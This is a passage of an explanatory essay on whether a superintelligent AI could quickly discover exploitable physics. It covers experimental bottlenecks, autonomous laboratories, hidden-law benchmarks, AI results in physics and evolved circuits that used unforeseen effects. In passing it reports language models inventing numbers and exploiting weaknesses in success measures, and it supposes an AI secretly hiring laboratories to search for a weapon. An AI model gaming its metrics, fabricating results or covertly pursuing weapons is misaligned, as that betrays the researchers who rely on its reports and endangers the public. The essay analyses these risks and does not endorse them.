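*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, makes the broader argument that many of the limits on AI lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Narayanan, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra uses self-driving cars to explain his idea. Developers have to test the cars in real conditions to learn how they fail. Collecting data takes time, and people may be reluctant to be test subjects while the developers fix the faults.

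This argument is mainly about how quickly AI will change the economy. Kapoor and Narayanan explain in a guide to the essay on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that companies have to turn a new capability into products, users have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws may have to change. An army with a new weapon, or an AI that wants to use one, can skip most of this. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in 2026 that an attacker does not have to wait for slow organisational adoption. For deliberate misuse, they rely on other arguments about whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI and how well society can prepare. Their speed limits are therefore a reason to expect slow testing, but they offer little protection once a weapon works.

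### How much faster could a project go?

Suppose that physical waiting takes up a fraction *f* of a project, and that thinking takes up the rest. If thinking becomes *s* times faster and nothing else changes, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors help little if part of a program has to run in sequence.

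A ten-year project might involve three years of waiting and seven of thinking, so *f* is 0.3. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, the seven years shrink to less than four weeks, but the three years of waiting remain. The project then takes about 3.07 years, a speed-up of about 3.3. If thinking became a million times faster instead, the project would finish less than a month sooner than that.

If the AI also chooses its experiments so well that it needs only half as many, the waiting time falls to a year and a half and the speed-up roughly doubles to 6.4. The table gives the same calculation for other projects.

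| Share of the project spent waiting | Speed-up if thinking is 100 times faster | Speed-up if the waiting also halves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 17 | 29 |
| 10 per cent | 9.2 | 17 |
| 30 per cent | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| 60 per cent | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 90 per cent | 1.1 | 2.2 |

All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of physics research is spent waiting for experiments, and researchers also think while their experiments run. But the formula does show that once thinking takes almost no time, more intelligence can speed up a project only by reducing the physical work. The disagreement is about how much it can reduce that work. Kelly expects discovery to need an enormous number of experiments, whoever is doing the thinking, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to need few.

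### Colliders and ceramics

Experiments delay discovery much more in some parts of physics than in others. Physicists published the theory behind the Higgs boson in 1964 and found the particle 48 years later, using the Large Hadron Collider. CERN's member states approved the collider in 1994, and it cost several billion dollars even though it reused a 27-kilometre tunnel dug for an earlier one. Engineers first sent beams around it in September 2008. Nine days later, a faulty electrical connection caused damage that took more than a year to repair. Physicists then needed about two years of high-energy collisions to find the particle, because only about one collision in several billion produces a Higgs boson.

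A superintelligence could have shortened this history considerably. Physicists did not plan serious searches for the particle until the mid-1970s, and a better engineer might have noticed the faulty connection. But someone would still have had to dig a tunnel, make well over a thousand large superconducting magnets, and collide protons for long enough to see a rare event.

Gravitational waves took even longer to detect. Einstein predicted them in 1916, and the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) in the United States first detected one in September 2015. Theorists caused part of the 99-year delay. Einstein came to doubt in the 1930s that the waves existed, and physicists were still arguing in the 1950s about whether the waves carried energy. A superintelligence might have settled this almost at once. It would then have needed an instrument that could measure a change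 of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, roughly a four-hundredth of the width of a proton, in the length of a four-kilometre arm. The US government approved LIGO in 1990 and spent about 1.1 billion dollars on it. The observatory ran on and off from 2002 to 2010 without detecting a wave, and engineers then spent several years installing better equipment.

However, astronomers had good evidence for gravitational waves more than 30 years before LIGO detected them directly. In 1974 Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor used an existing radio telescope to discover a pair of dead stars orbiting each other. Within a few years, Taylor and his colleagues had shown that the orbit was shrinking at about the rate expected if the stars were losing energy to gravitational waves. A clever choice of what to observe let them find this evidence without waiting for a direct detection.

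Discoveries on a laboratory bench can be much faster. Bednorz and Müller submitted their paper on the first copper-oxide superconductor in April 1986, and by early 1987 other researchers had found the yttrium ceramic. A batch takes a day or two to bake, so groups around the world could check the claim and try their own variations within weeks. Physicists confirmed nuclear fission just as quickly. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the chemical evidence in Berlin in December 1938, and by mid-January Otto Frisch had detected the fragments of split nuclei in Copenhagen with simple equipment.

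Putting these discoveries to use took longer. The copper-oxide ceramics are brittle, and manufacturers needed about 20 years to make long lengths of good wire from the yttrium compound. The first fission bomb came six and a half years after Hahn and Strassmann's experiment, even with a huge wartime effort.

Experiments are slowest in the search for new particles, which is also the research least useful for building a weapon. So Kelly's collider, his most striking example, is the least relevant one here. Emergent phenomena are the most likely source of useful surprises, and researchers have often found them with small, cheap equipment. Experiments still slow bench-top research, but perhaps by weeks or years instead of decades.

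### Fewer rounds and faster tests

Experiments that do not depend on each other can run at the same time. If each of a thousand samples takes a month to test, a thousand laboratories can test them all in a month. But if 20 experiments take a month each, and the design of each one depends on the result of the last, the work takes 20 months however many laboratories there are.

Good planning can sometimes turn such a sequence into a single batch. Suppose one of 1,024 theories is true, and the theories are numbered from 0 to 1,023 in ten-digit binary. One experiment could determine the first digit of the true theory's number, another the second, and so on. No experiment depends on the result of another, so ten laboratories could finish in the time one experiment takes.

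This works only if there is a feasible experiment for every digit and the true theory is on the list. In real research, people often learn from early results that the apparatus is faulty or that the true theory is one nobody had considered. A superintelligence would foresee more of these problems than people do, but it would have the most trouble with an unknown effect, because it would have less reason to trust that its list was complete.

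Researchers can also choose systems that give quick results. Some bacteria double in 20 minutes, while a new generation of mice takes about ten weeks, so geneticists use bacteria where they can. In 1995 researchers in California put up to 128 compounds, including copper-oxide superconductors, on one small plate as thin films and tested them together. The case of magnesium diboride suggests that some useful, unexpected discoveries may need only a calculation and a sample bought from a supplier.

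All these methods support the view that a superintelligence would need far less time than people do. None would reduce the time to zero, and how much they could save depends on the physical effect being studied. It is easy to measure the resistance of hundreds of samples at once, but much harder to run hundreds of experiments that each need a reactor.

### A century of progress in a decade

Research has become less productive as the easier discoveries have run out. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared research effort with results in several fields. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, they estimated that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country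 has to double its research effort in that time to keep growing at the same rate.

If this continued for a century, a year's worth of progress would end up needing about 200 times as much research as it does now (2^(100/13)). To fit that century of progress into a decade, researchers would also have to advance ten times as fast, so by the end they would need about 2,000 times today's research effort.

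Forethought's paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could supply effort on this scale and drive a century of technological progress in a decade or less. It estimates that human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, and that research effort by AI could grow about 25-fold a year if recent trends continue. If AI systems matched the world's human researchers and then kept growing at that rate, their research effort would pass 2,000 times the human total in under two and a half years.

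But Bloom and his colleagues measured research effort mainly by spending, adjusted for the wages of skilled workers. That spending pays for laboratories, materials and technicians as well as for thinking, so 2,000 times as many minds sharing today's laboratories would not be 2,000 times the research effort by that measure. Their figures also cover improvements to existing technology far better than unexpected discoveries like fission, so they are of little use for estimating how long it takes to find a completely new effect.

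Forethought's forecast therefore assumes that AI can replace or speed up much of the physical work, through better-chosen experiments, simulation and eventually robots. By the formula, if physical work takes 30 per cent of a project and thinking becomes 100 times faster, a tenfold speed-up requires the physical part to take less than a third of its present time. That seems plausible for testing small samples, but not for building colliders. Overall progress could also average a century's worth in a decade if software and mathematics advanced much faster than that while experimental physics lagged behind.

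### Laboratories that run themselves

Robots are the most direct way to do more experiments. Researchers have begun to use them in autonomous laboratories, where software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. The best-known example is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Its robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and examine the products with X-rays. Software trained on published recipes proposes how to make each target material, interprets the X-ray patterns and suggests a new recipe if the first one fails.

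In November 2023 the A-Lab's developers reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and described the compounds as new. The chemists Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and their colleagues re-examined the results and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They judged that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different metals share the same positions in the crystal at random. The calculations behind the targets had placed each metal in a separate position. The two arrangements can produce very similar X-ray patterns, and the software did not reliably distinguish them. The developers replied that they had aimed to demonstrate what an autonomous laboratory could do. The robots did work quickly, but making compounds faster does little to speed discovery if the results are misidentified.

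Later projects have had clearer goals. At North Carolina State University, Milad Abolhasani's group studied cadmium selenide quantum dots, tiny crystals whose colour depends on their size. Earlier autonomous laboratories of this type pumped a mixture of chemicals through a thin tube, waited for the reaction to settle, then took one measurement. In 2025 the group reported a system that keeps changing the mixture and measures it about every half second as it flows. It collected at least ten times as much data in the same time. The system reduced *f* by taking measurements while earlier laboratories would have been waiting, although the chemistry itself was no faster.

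Also in 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a system called CRESt to look for a better fuel-cell catalyst. CRESt combines robots with AI models that draw on scientific papers, images and earlier results. In three months it explored more than 900 chemical mixtures and ran 3,500 electrical tests. The best catalyst contained eight elements and gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. The researchers described CRESt as an assistant, and people still did much of the troubleshooting.

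In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a larger experiment. They connected OpenAI's GPT-5 model to Ginkgo's automated laboratory and asked it to make a protein more cheaply, using the contents of broken-up cells instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures over six rounds, and the cost fell by 40 per cent. This is the companies' own account, and it concerns a single, well-studied protein. The robots could test thousands of mixtures in parallel, but the rounds had to run in sequence because GPT-5 needed the results of each one to plan the next.

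In each of these projects, people chose a known effect and told the system what to measure. A search for unknown effects would be harder, because a robot that measures only colour will not detect that a sample has become magnetic. The software would need to request many kinds of measurement on each sample, at different temperatures and pressures, and distinguish real effects from equipment faults.

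The number of possible materials also slows discovery. Suppose one autonomous laboratory could make and thoroughly test 100 samples a day, far more than the A-Lab managed. Trying one recipe for each of the 1.6 million combinations of four elements would take about 44 years, and trying all 130 million recipes would take more than 3,500. A thousand such laboratories could try all 130 million in under four years, or in about two weeks if an AI could use theory to discard 99 per cent of them. A government could build a thousand laboratories, but an AI working in secret would have to hire other people's and risk their staff noticing what it was looking for.

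## What have AI systems discovered in physics so far?

By October 2026, AI systems had found new consequences of known laws and better fits to experimental data, but no new fundamental law. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, report that AI agents had solved important open problems in mathematics on their own but had not achieved a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. (An agent is a language model with tools, such as web search and the ability to run programs.)

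This record is evidence about the second step of the argument, that an AI could find an unknown effect with the data and experiments available to it. Nobody can test this step directly, because nobody knows which effects remain to be found. Researchers have instead built hidden-law tests, in which a model must experiment in a simulated world to discover its altered laws. The testers know the correct answer, and the model cannot have read it.

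### Exploring worlds with altered laws

*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models. The test, called LongChang, places a model in a simulated room containing balls and boxes. The model can push, throw, hold and release the objects, and it can build tools such as a pendulum or a weighing platform. After each action, it receives the objects' new positions and motions as text. It is told to explore freely and report what it learns within 100 turns, but not that the physical laws may have changed.

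The test uses 15 versions of the room. One obeys ordinary physics, and each of the others has one altered law. For example:

- Heavier objects fall more slowly. Their acceleration is *g*√(*m*₀/*m*), where *g* is the ordinary acceleration, *m* is the object's mass and *m*₀ is one unit of mass. A ball of four units therefore falls with half the ordinary acceleration.
- Gravity grows stronger and weaker by 30 per cent in a six-second cycle.
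- Balls swap colours when they collide.
- A force drives the red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object pauses the force for ten seconds.

Another language model then reads the final report and the full record of the run. The run counts as a discovery only if the report states the law correctly, including which objects it affects and under what conditions, and the recorded experiments support every claim in the report. The table gives the results for six of the 12 models, as percentages of runs in the altered rooms.

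| Model | Law correct | All claims supported | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 19.0 | 97.6 | 16.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 16.7 | 0 | 0 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | 7.1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 0 | 38.1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 0 | 19.0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |

The other six models made no discoveries either. The percentages are based on 42 runs, three in each of the 14 altered rooms, so GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 7 of them.

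GPT-6 Astra's best runs look like real experimental work. In one, the red ball started moving again while the model was holding the blue ball. The model postponed its planned collision, measured how long the red ball took to restart, and tested whether pushing the blue ball would reset the delay. The push did reset it, and the model worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash encountered a similar restart but continued with its original plan.

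In another run, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided and changed back when they collided again. The balls might have been swapping colours, or each might have been flipping from one colour to the other. GPT-6 Astra then made two red balls collide. Both would stay red if balls swapped colours, and both would turn blue if they flipped. They stayed red, as swapping predicted. Like Cavendish when he moved his lead balls, the model had chosen an experiment that could distinguish between the two explanations.

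### How the models failed

Some models failed by stopping too soon. Gemini 3.7 Flash used only 11 turns on average, and GPT-6 Astra used about 40. When Yang and colleagues raised the limit to 500 turns, GPT-6 Astra did no better, because it still stopped at about 40, sometimes with questions unanswered. Two models from the GLM family kept going longer, using about 90 turns each, and built working tools in every run, but still made no discoveries.

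Other reports contained only part of a law. In one room, red balls attract each other with a force that weakens with distance. GPT-6 Astra reported that the two balls it tested attracted each other, but did not establish how the force depended on distance or whether it also acted between other red balls.

The models also reported false discoveries. In the ordinary room, a DeepSeek model concluded that a decorative grey tile had less friction than the rest of the floor, because a ball travelled further on it after an equal push. But the ball was already moving before each push, so its starting speed could explain the difference. Of the 36 reports on the ordinary room, 13 claimed an altered law that did not exist or gave an unsupported explanation.

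Yang and colleagues also varied the help that GPT-6 Astra received. When they told it to look for altered laws and gave it a clue, it succeeded in 12 of 42 runs instead of 7. Without the ability to build tools, it succeeded in 2. With numbers this small, chance could account for much of the difference. The model also failed completely in three harder rooms, which an AI had designed by changing or combining laws from the original rooms.

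GPT-6 Astra's lead over the other models is less certain than it looks in the table. Claude Opus 5 stated the law correctly in 7 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 8, so nearly all the difference between them comes from the check on evidence. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, is also an OpenAI model, and it gave the two OpenAI models tested the highest marks on that check. They may have earned those marks by making more careful claims, since one unsupported claim is enough to fail a report. Having a human or another company's model judge the reports could show whether GPT-6.1 Sol favored them. The other main result, that even the best models usually miss the altered law, depends much less on the judge.

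### When the model knows what to look for

Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, asked 11 language models to find the laws of 22 simulated worlds, and told them that these laws might differ from ours. A model chooses the starting positions, speeds and charges of some test particles, and receives their later positions with a small random error. After several rounds, it submits a written explanation and a program that predicts how particles move. In some worlds, forces fade unusually quickly with distance. Others contain invisible particles, extra dimensions or a force that repeatedly switches between attraction and repulsion.

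A model passes a world if the program's predictions are accurate and a judge gives the explanation at least 9 out of 10 under a marking scheme written by people. Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier Anthropic model, passed 26.4 per cent of the worlds on a single attempt and 50 per cent within five attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 21.7 per cent on a single attempt and 36.4 per cent within five. Its predecessor, GPT-5.4, passed only 0.9 per cent on a single attempt, so performance was improving quickly.

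Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4 per cent of its attempts and, with five attempts at each world, passed 50 per cent of the worlds at least once. If all the worlds had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 78 per cent (1 − (1 − 0.264)⁵). It was lower because the model failed some worlds every time. The hardest worlds contained hidden structure, such as invisible particles, several kinds of particle or extra dimensions. This is discouraging for the prospect of today's models finding new fundamental physics, since an undiscovered particle is also hidden structure.

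GPT-5.5 made more accurate predictions than Claude Opus 4.7, but its explanations improved little after the fourth round of experiments. Wiemann and colleagues think the model tended to settle on a formula early and adjust its numbers without revising the idea behind it. They also cite an analysis of AI agents in eight scientific fields, which found that the agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of the recorded runs, including some that ended with the right answer.

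Here too, the judge and the most successful model came from the same company, Anthropic. But the judge preferred GPT-5.5's explanations when the models had only two, four or eight rounds of experiments, which is evidence that it didn't simply favour Anthropic's model.

Both tests demand more understanding than building a weapon would. Newcomen built a useful steam engine without a theory of heat, and a formula that predicts well may be enough to design a device even if the explanation behind it is wrong. LongChang would count a run as a failure if the model only noticed a strange attraction between two balls, but the model would still have found something people could investigate.

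In other respects, the tests are easier than real research. Every altered room contains an effect that the model can find with the objects in it, and each experiment costs almost nothing and ends immediately. Real researchers have no guarantee that there is an effect they can find, and people have already spent centuries looking for the easier ones. The results give some evidence of how well models reason from experiments, but they cannot show how many useful effects are left to discover.

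### Solving problems that people set

Models do much better when someone else has chosen the theory and the question. For TheoPhysEval, Chandra and colleagues collected 50 problems from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to quantum gravity. The answers were unpublished and hard to guess. A leading expert could typically solve one in a day or less, while physicists in neighbouring fields would need considerably longer. One problem is to take a published calculation about a relative of black holes in five-dimensional spacetime and find the corresponding result in four dimensions.

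| Model | Problems solved with web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Each model attempted the set only once under each condition, so differences of a few problems may be due to chance. But the best scores are high for research-level work, and GPT-6 Astra's answers cost less than three dollars each on average. Graders at first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the expert solutions.

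No model solved the problem that required finding an equation to produce a given curve. This reverses most physics problems, in which the solver starts from a law and works out what follows. The failure is weak evidence that the models are worse at finding laws than at applying them, because it is only one problem and its solution involved some play on the wording. But the models also did poorly on hidden-law tests despite their near-perfect calculations.

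Older tests had given a much lower estimate of what models could do. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to re-examine six widely used sets of physics problems, and found that faults in the tests had caused many of the models' apparent mistakes. One grading program gave no marks for the answer *P*/(3√6) because the official solution was √6*P*/18, which is the same number. Other problems had incorrect official solutions or left out a necessary assumption. In the three sets taken from public sources, the physicists blamed the model for only 4 of the 152 failures they examined.

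OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3 per cent on CritPt, a difficult set of problems written by researchers, and 87.5 per cent after corrections. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the first covers 70 problems and the second only 54, and the physicists had to work out their own solutions because they did not have the official ones. Under the new grading, the model already scored 82.6 per cent on 56 of the original, unrepaired problems, so most of the rise came from how the answers were marked.

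These results leave little doubt that the best models can solve well-posed physics problems. Chandra and colleagues explain why this has not yet led to breakthroughs. A theoretical physicist first has to construct a theory, decide what to ask about it and turn the question into a calculation. In their experience, agents propose questions that physicists find uninteresting and are not good at switching to a simpler problem when the original is too hard. They stress that this is an impression they have not measured.

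A poor sense of what is interesting might matter less in weapons research, where the user cares only whether an effect is useful. But someone would still have to choose which of many possible calculations to do.

### A formula for gluons

The clearest AI contribution to fundamental theory so far concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists calculate the probability of each outcome of a collision from a quantity called a scattering amplitude. A gluon's spin can point along its direction of motion (labeled plus) or against it (minus). According to a standard argument, the amplitude is zero in the simplest approximation if only one gluon is minus.

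Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) show in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* that the standard argument fails when the gluons line up in a certain way, because one step then amounts to dividing by zero. They then calculate the amplitude for this case. The general expression soon becomes unmanageable, with 1, 2, 8 and 32 terms for three, four, five and six gluons. But when a single minus gluon decays into plus gluons, the expression reduces to a simple product, and the main part of the amplitude is always +1, −1 or 0.

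OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured the formula for any number of gluons, and an unreleased OpenAI model proved it. Guevara and colleagues checked the result by hand with an established method. They credit the models with the formula and its proof, but not with choosing the question or noticing the exception. OpenAI had an interest in the result because some of the researchers worked there.

The formula is a new consequence of known laws. Nobody could use it to build anything, because it requires gluons to line up in a way that is impossible in ordinary spacetime. They could do so only if their momenta were complex numbers or if spacetime had two dimensions of time. Such calculations can still help physicists understand the theory and find simpler ways to use it.

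It is debatable how surprising the result was. *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* (2026) notes that the standard claim that these amplitudes are zero applies only to gluons moving in generic directions. It adds that Guevara and colleagues confirmed an existing conjecture that the amplitudes are nonzero in special cases. The AI therefore found an exact formula for amplitudes that physicists already had reason to suspect were nonzero.

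Physicists have contested other claims more strongly, including Chandrasekaran's quantum-gravity preprint, described earlier. The gluon formula is easier to trust because the theory of gluons already exists, so anyone with the right training can check the formula by calculation.

### What a checked proof guarantees

Some researchers now use computers to check AI-written arguments. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) describes how a physicist or an AI can write definitions, assumptions and proofs in a language that a program checks line by line. This method has already exposed an error in a widely cited 2006 paper on theories with two Higgs fields, where a stability condition missed some special cases. But the program confirms only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Someone still has to decide whether the definitions describe the intended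 physics and whether the assumptions hold in the real world.

One of the best-known AI results in mathematics concerns the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof, along with a version for computers to check, that a solution that starts out smooth can break down in a finite time under a suitable external force. The equations treat a fluid as perfectly continuous, while real water consists of molecules. The proof therefore shows where the equations would stop describing water, and does not provide a way to make water release unlimited energy.

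A checked proof would help someone design a weapon from known physics by removing one source of mistakes. They would still have to test the device, since their assumptions about its materials could be wrong.

### Rediscovering the top quark

In *Autonomous Discovery of Particle Physics Theories from Experimental Data*, Alexander, Bradley and colleagues (2026) present ALBERT, a system that proposes whole theories. ALBERT assembles them from about 200 symbols for particles, symmetries and interactions, using grammatical rules that exclude meaningless combinations. Even under tight restrictions, there are more than 10⁵⁰ possible theories. To keep the answer out of ALBERT's training data, they trained it only on 100,000 randomly generated theories.

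The researchers then gave ALBERT the symmetries behind the known forces and the particles that experimenters had confirmed before 1990. The list left out the top quark, the tau neutrino and the Higgs boson. They rewarded ALBERT for theories that were mathematically consistent, did not predict particles that experimenters should already have seen, and matched a measurement of the W boson's mass. After 320 attempts, it had found six theories that contained a particle with the properties of the top quark. The best fits gave this particle a mass of 178.9 GeV, compared with the measured 172.5 GeV. The training and search took less than an hour on one processor.

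Consistency alone does much of the work here. One of the conditions requires the electric charges in each family of particles to add up to zero, counting each quark three times because it comes in three "colours". Without the top quark, the third family contains the bottom quark, with a charge of −1/3, and the tau, with a charge of −1. They add up to

3 × (−1/3) + (−1) = −2

A quark with a charge of +2/3 supplies the missing +2. The tau neutrino has no charge, so it does not affect the sum. Physicists expected the top quark for similar reasons after the discovery of the bottom quark in 1977, and they estimated its mass indirectly before experimenters found it in 1995.

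ALBERT's estimate of the top quark's mass is the more impressive part, but it depends on a single measurement. Raising the top quark's mass by 1 GeV raises the predicted W mass by about 0.006 GeV, while doubling the Higgs boson's mass lowers it by about 0.04 GeV. Many combinations of top quark and Higgs masses therefore fit equally well. ALBERT's stated uncertainty of 5 GeV for the top quark's mass is the spread of the best fits from 100 searches, so it depends on the search method as well as the data.

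This was also not a strict test of what someone could have known in 1990, because the W measurement comes from a report published in 2002, seven years after the discovery of the top quark. Although ALBERT had never been given any text about the Standard Model, the people who wrote its grammar and chose its rewards knew the theory well, so it had considerable help in rediscovering part of a known law.

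Alexander and colleagues hope to apply the method to more precise data from future colliders, where it might reveal a new heavy particle. That would be a great discovery but, as explained earlier, it would have almost no practical use.

### Better fits in the laboratory

Experimental physicists have used agents for more ordinary tasks. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (Reed, Daly and colleagues, 2026) describes six projects in which people set the goal and an agent repeatedly proposed a solution, measured how good it was and tried again. In one, the agent found a model of how a defect in a boron nitride crystal absorbs and emits light. The model fits the researchers' data better than published models do. In another, an agent worked out the magnetic directions of 2,178 tiny magnets from blurred images.

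The first result is a better fit to data and the second is a better analysis. Neither involves a new law, although a good model of a defect might eventually lead to the discovery of a new effect. Reed and colleagues warn that language models sometimes invent numbers, exploit weaknesses in the measure of success or favour models that make no physical sense. Reed's team therefore fixes that measure before the search begins and makes a human researcher responsible for the conclusions. Nobody could fix the measure in advance when searching for an unknown effect.

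### Prediction without principles

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, argue that AI may be moving away from the kind of discovery that made Einstein famous. They divide the history of physics into three broad stages: ancient astronomers predicted eclipses from repeating patterns, Kepler found mathematical laws for the motion of the planets, and Newton and Einstein later explained many such laws with a few principles.

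Early programs such as BACON and Eureqa searched for explicit equations. Some of the best-known recent systems, including AlphaFold and the weather model GraphCast, predict very accurately without producing a simple law. Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks. They give examples of AI discoveries for the first two but only a question mark for the third.

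They acknowledge that the trend is only approximate and reflects what researchers have chosen to build. Some results from 2026 do not fit it. GPT-5.2 Pro produced an explicit formula, and ALBERT writes down complete theories. The gap at the top of their classification is better supported, because both systems worked within a framework that people had already invented.

This gap would matter less for weapons than for the progress of physics. Discovering nuclear fission and the copper-oxide superconductors, for example, required no new mathematical framework. A system that could only predict which materials behave strangely might find a useful emergent phenomenon without explaining it. Shalyt and colleagues also raise the possibility that future AI systems will make mathematical discoveries they cannot explain to people. A device designed using such unexplained discoveries would come closer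 to strong uncontainability than anything in the present record.

### Models trained on the past

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed a more direct test of whether AI can discover a framework. Someone would train a model only on texts from before Einstein discovered relativity and see whether it could arrive at the theory. The model couldn't simply remember the answer, and it would work from evidence that was available at the time.

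Several suitable models exist, but none is known to have passed. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, a small model trained for about $1,440 on books published between 1880 and 1914. It imitates the style of the period well, but it also produced the self-contradictory instruction that a photographic exposure "must not exceed one second at least". Such a model seems unlikely to derive the curvature of spacetime.

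Larger models have followed. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares how well models whose training texts end in years from 1875 to 1930 predict text from before and after their cut-offs. The largest, Talkie-1930, has 13 billion adjustable parameters, nearly 17 times as many as GPT-1914. TypewriterLM, whose texts end in 1913, needs about 30 per cent more information to reproduce each character of the later texts than for the earlier ones. This suggests that the later texts are less familiar to it, but the comparison does not test whether the model can reason about physics.

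A failure by one of these models would be weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do, because the models are small and the supply of old books is limited. A success would be much more informative, provided that no modern knowledge had leaked into the training text or the prompts. A scanned book may have a modern introduction, for example, or a researcher may ask a question that gives away the answer.

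For the danger discussed here, nuclear fission would be a better subject for the test than relativity. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and split some of its nuclei without realising it. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nuclei might have broken into large pieces, but few physicists took the idea seriously until Hahn and Strassmann's results more than four years later. Researchers could train a model on texts up to 1937 and ask it to explain the puzzling uranium results. It might succeed only by finding Noddack's paper, but even that would show that an AI could recognise an overlooked source of enormous energy in published work.

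## Do machines already exploit physical effects their designers did not foresee?

A machine can use a physical effect without being able to describe it. In hidden-law tests, a model succeeds only if it states the altered law. But for decades engineers have used search programs that contain no theory of physics. Such a program makes random changes to a design, tests the results and keeps the designs that score best. The resulting design can depend on a physical effect the engineers never considered.

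Whether a program exploits unforeseen effects depends largely on whether it tests its designs on real hardware or in a simulation. An engineer designing a circuit works from a simplified model in which, for example, two components affect each other only if a wire connects them. If the program tests its designs on real hardware, any effect that raises the score can shape the result, even if the engineer's model leaves it out. In a simulation, the program can use only the effects a programmer included and any mistakes in the simulation.

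### A circuit that distinguished two tones

The best-known example comes from the University of Sussex in the 1990s. Adrian Thompson (1997) describes it in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. He used 100 of the 4,096 cells on a chip, which are small logic units that software can rewire. A string of 1,800 ones and zeros determined what each of the 100 cells did and how it connected to its neighbours.

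The circuit had to distinguish two tones, at 1 and 10 kilohertz, by producing a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally use a clock or a timing component for this, but Thompson provided neither. A signal crosses a cell in a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought 100 cells could not do the task.

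The program began with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured how much the average output voltage differed between the tones. It then kept the best string and made 49 new ones by combining and slightly altering the more successful strings. None of the first 50 circuits could distinguish the tones. After about 4,100 rounds the best circuit distinguished them perfectly, and Thompson stopped the program after about 5,000. By then it had run roughly 250,000 five-second trials on a real chip, which took up about two weeks of the two-to-three-week experiment.

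Thompson then tested which cells mattered by fixing their outputs at constant values. Only 32 did, and a few of these had no connection through which they could affect the output. Fixing most of the unconnected cells impaired the circuit slightly, for example by adding stray pulses to the output, and fixing one impaired it severely. People often overstate this result by saying that the circuit stopped working without these cells. Thompson suggested that the unconnected cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic fields.

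Later analysis found that the circuit became completely inactive within a few tens of billionths of a second after the input voltage went high. Yet when the voltage dropped again, the circuit responded according to how long the pulse had lasted. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips behaved this way. A tiny electric charge probably built up or drained away slowly somewhere in the chip during the pulse, but the investigators could not establish where.

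### An oscillator that turned out to be a radio

In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported a similar surprise in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*. Layzell had built a board of programmable switches that could connect ten transistors in a huge number of ways. He wanted a search program to find a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that produces a voltage alternating 25,000 times a second. Engineers usually set the frequency with a capacitor and a resistor, but he provided no capacitors. Randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, so he also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get the search started.

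Layzell ran the search for an oscillator 20 times, and 10 runs produced one within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate steadily. They seem to have worked as radio receivers, amplifying signals from nearby computers, and these signals stayed stable for the two milliseconds each measurement lasted. The copper tracks on the board served as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very high resistance needed to pick up the weak signals.

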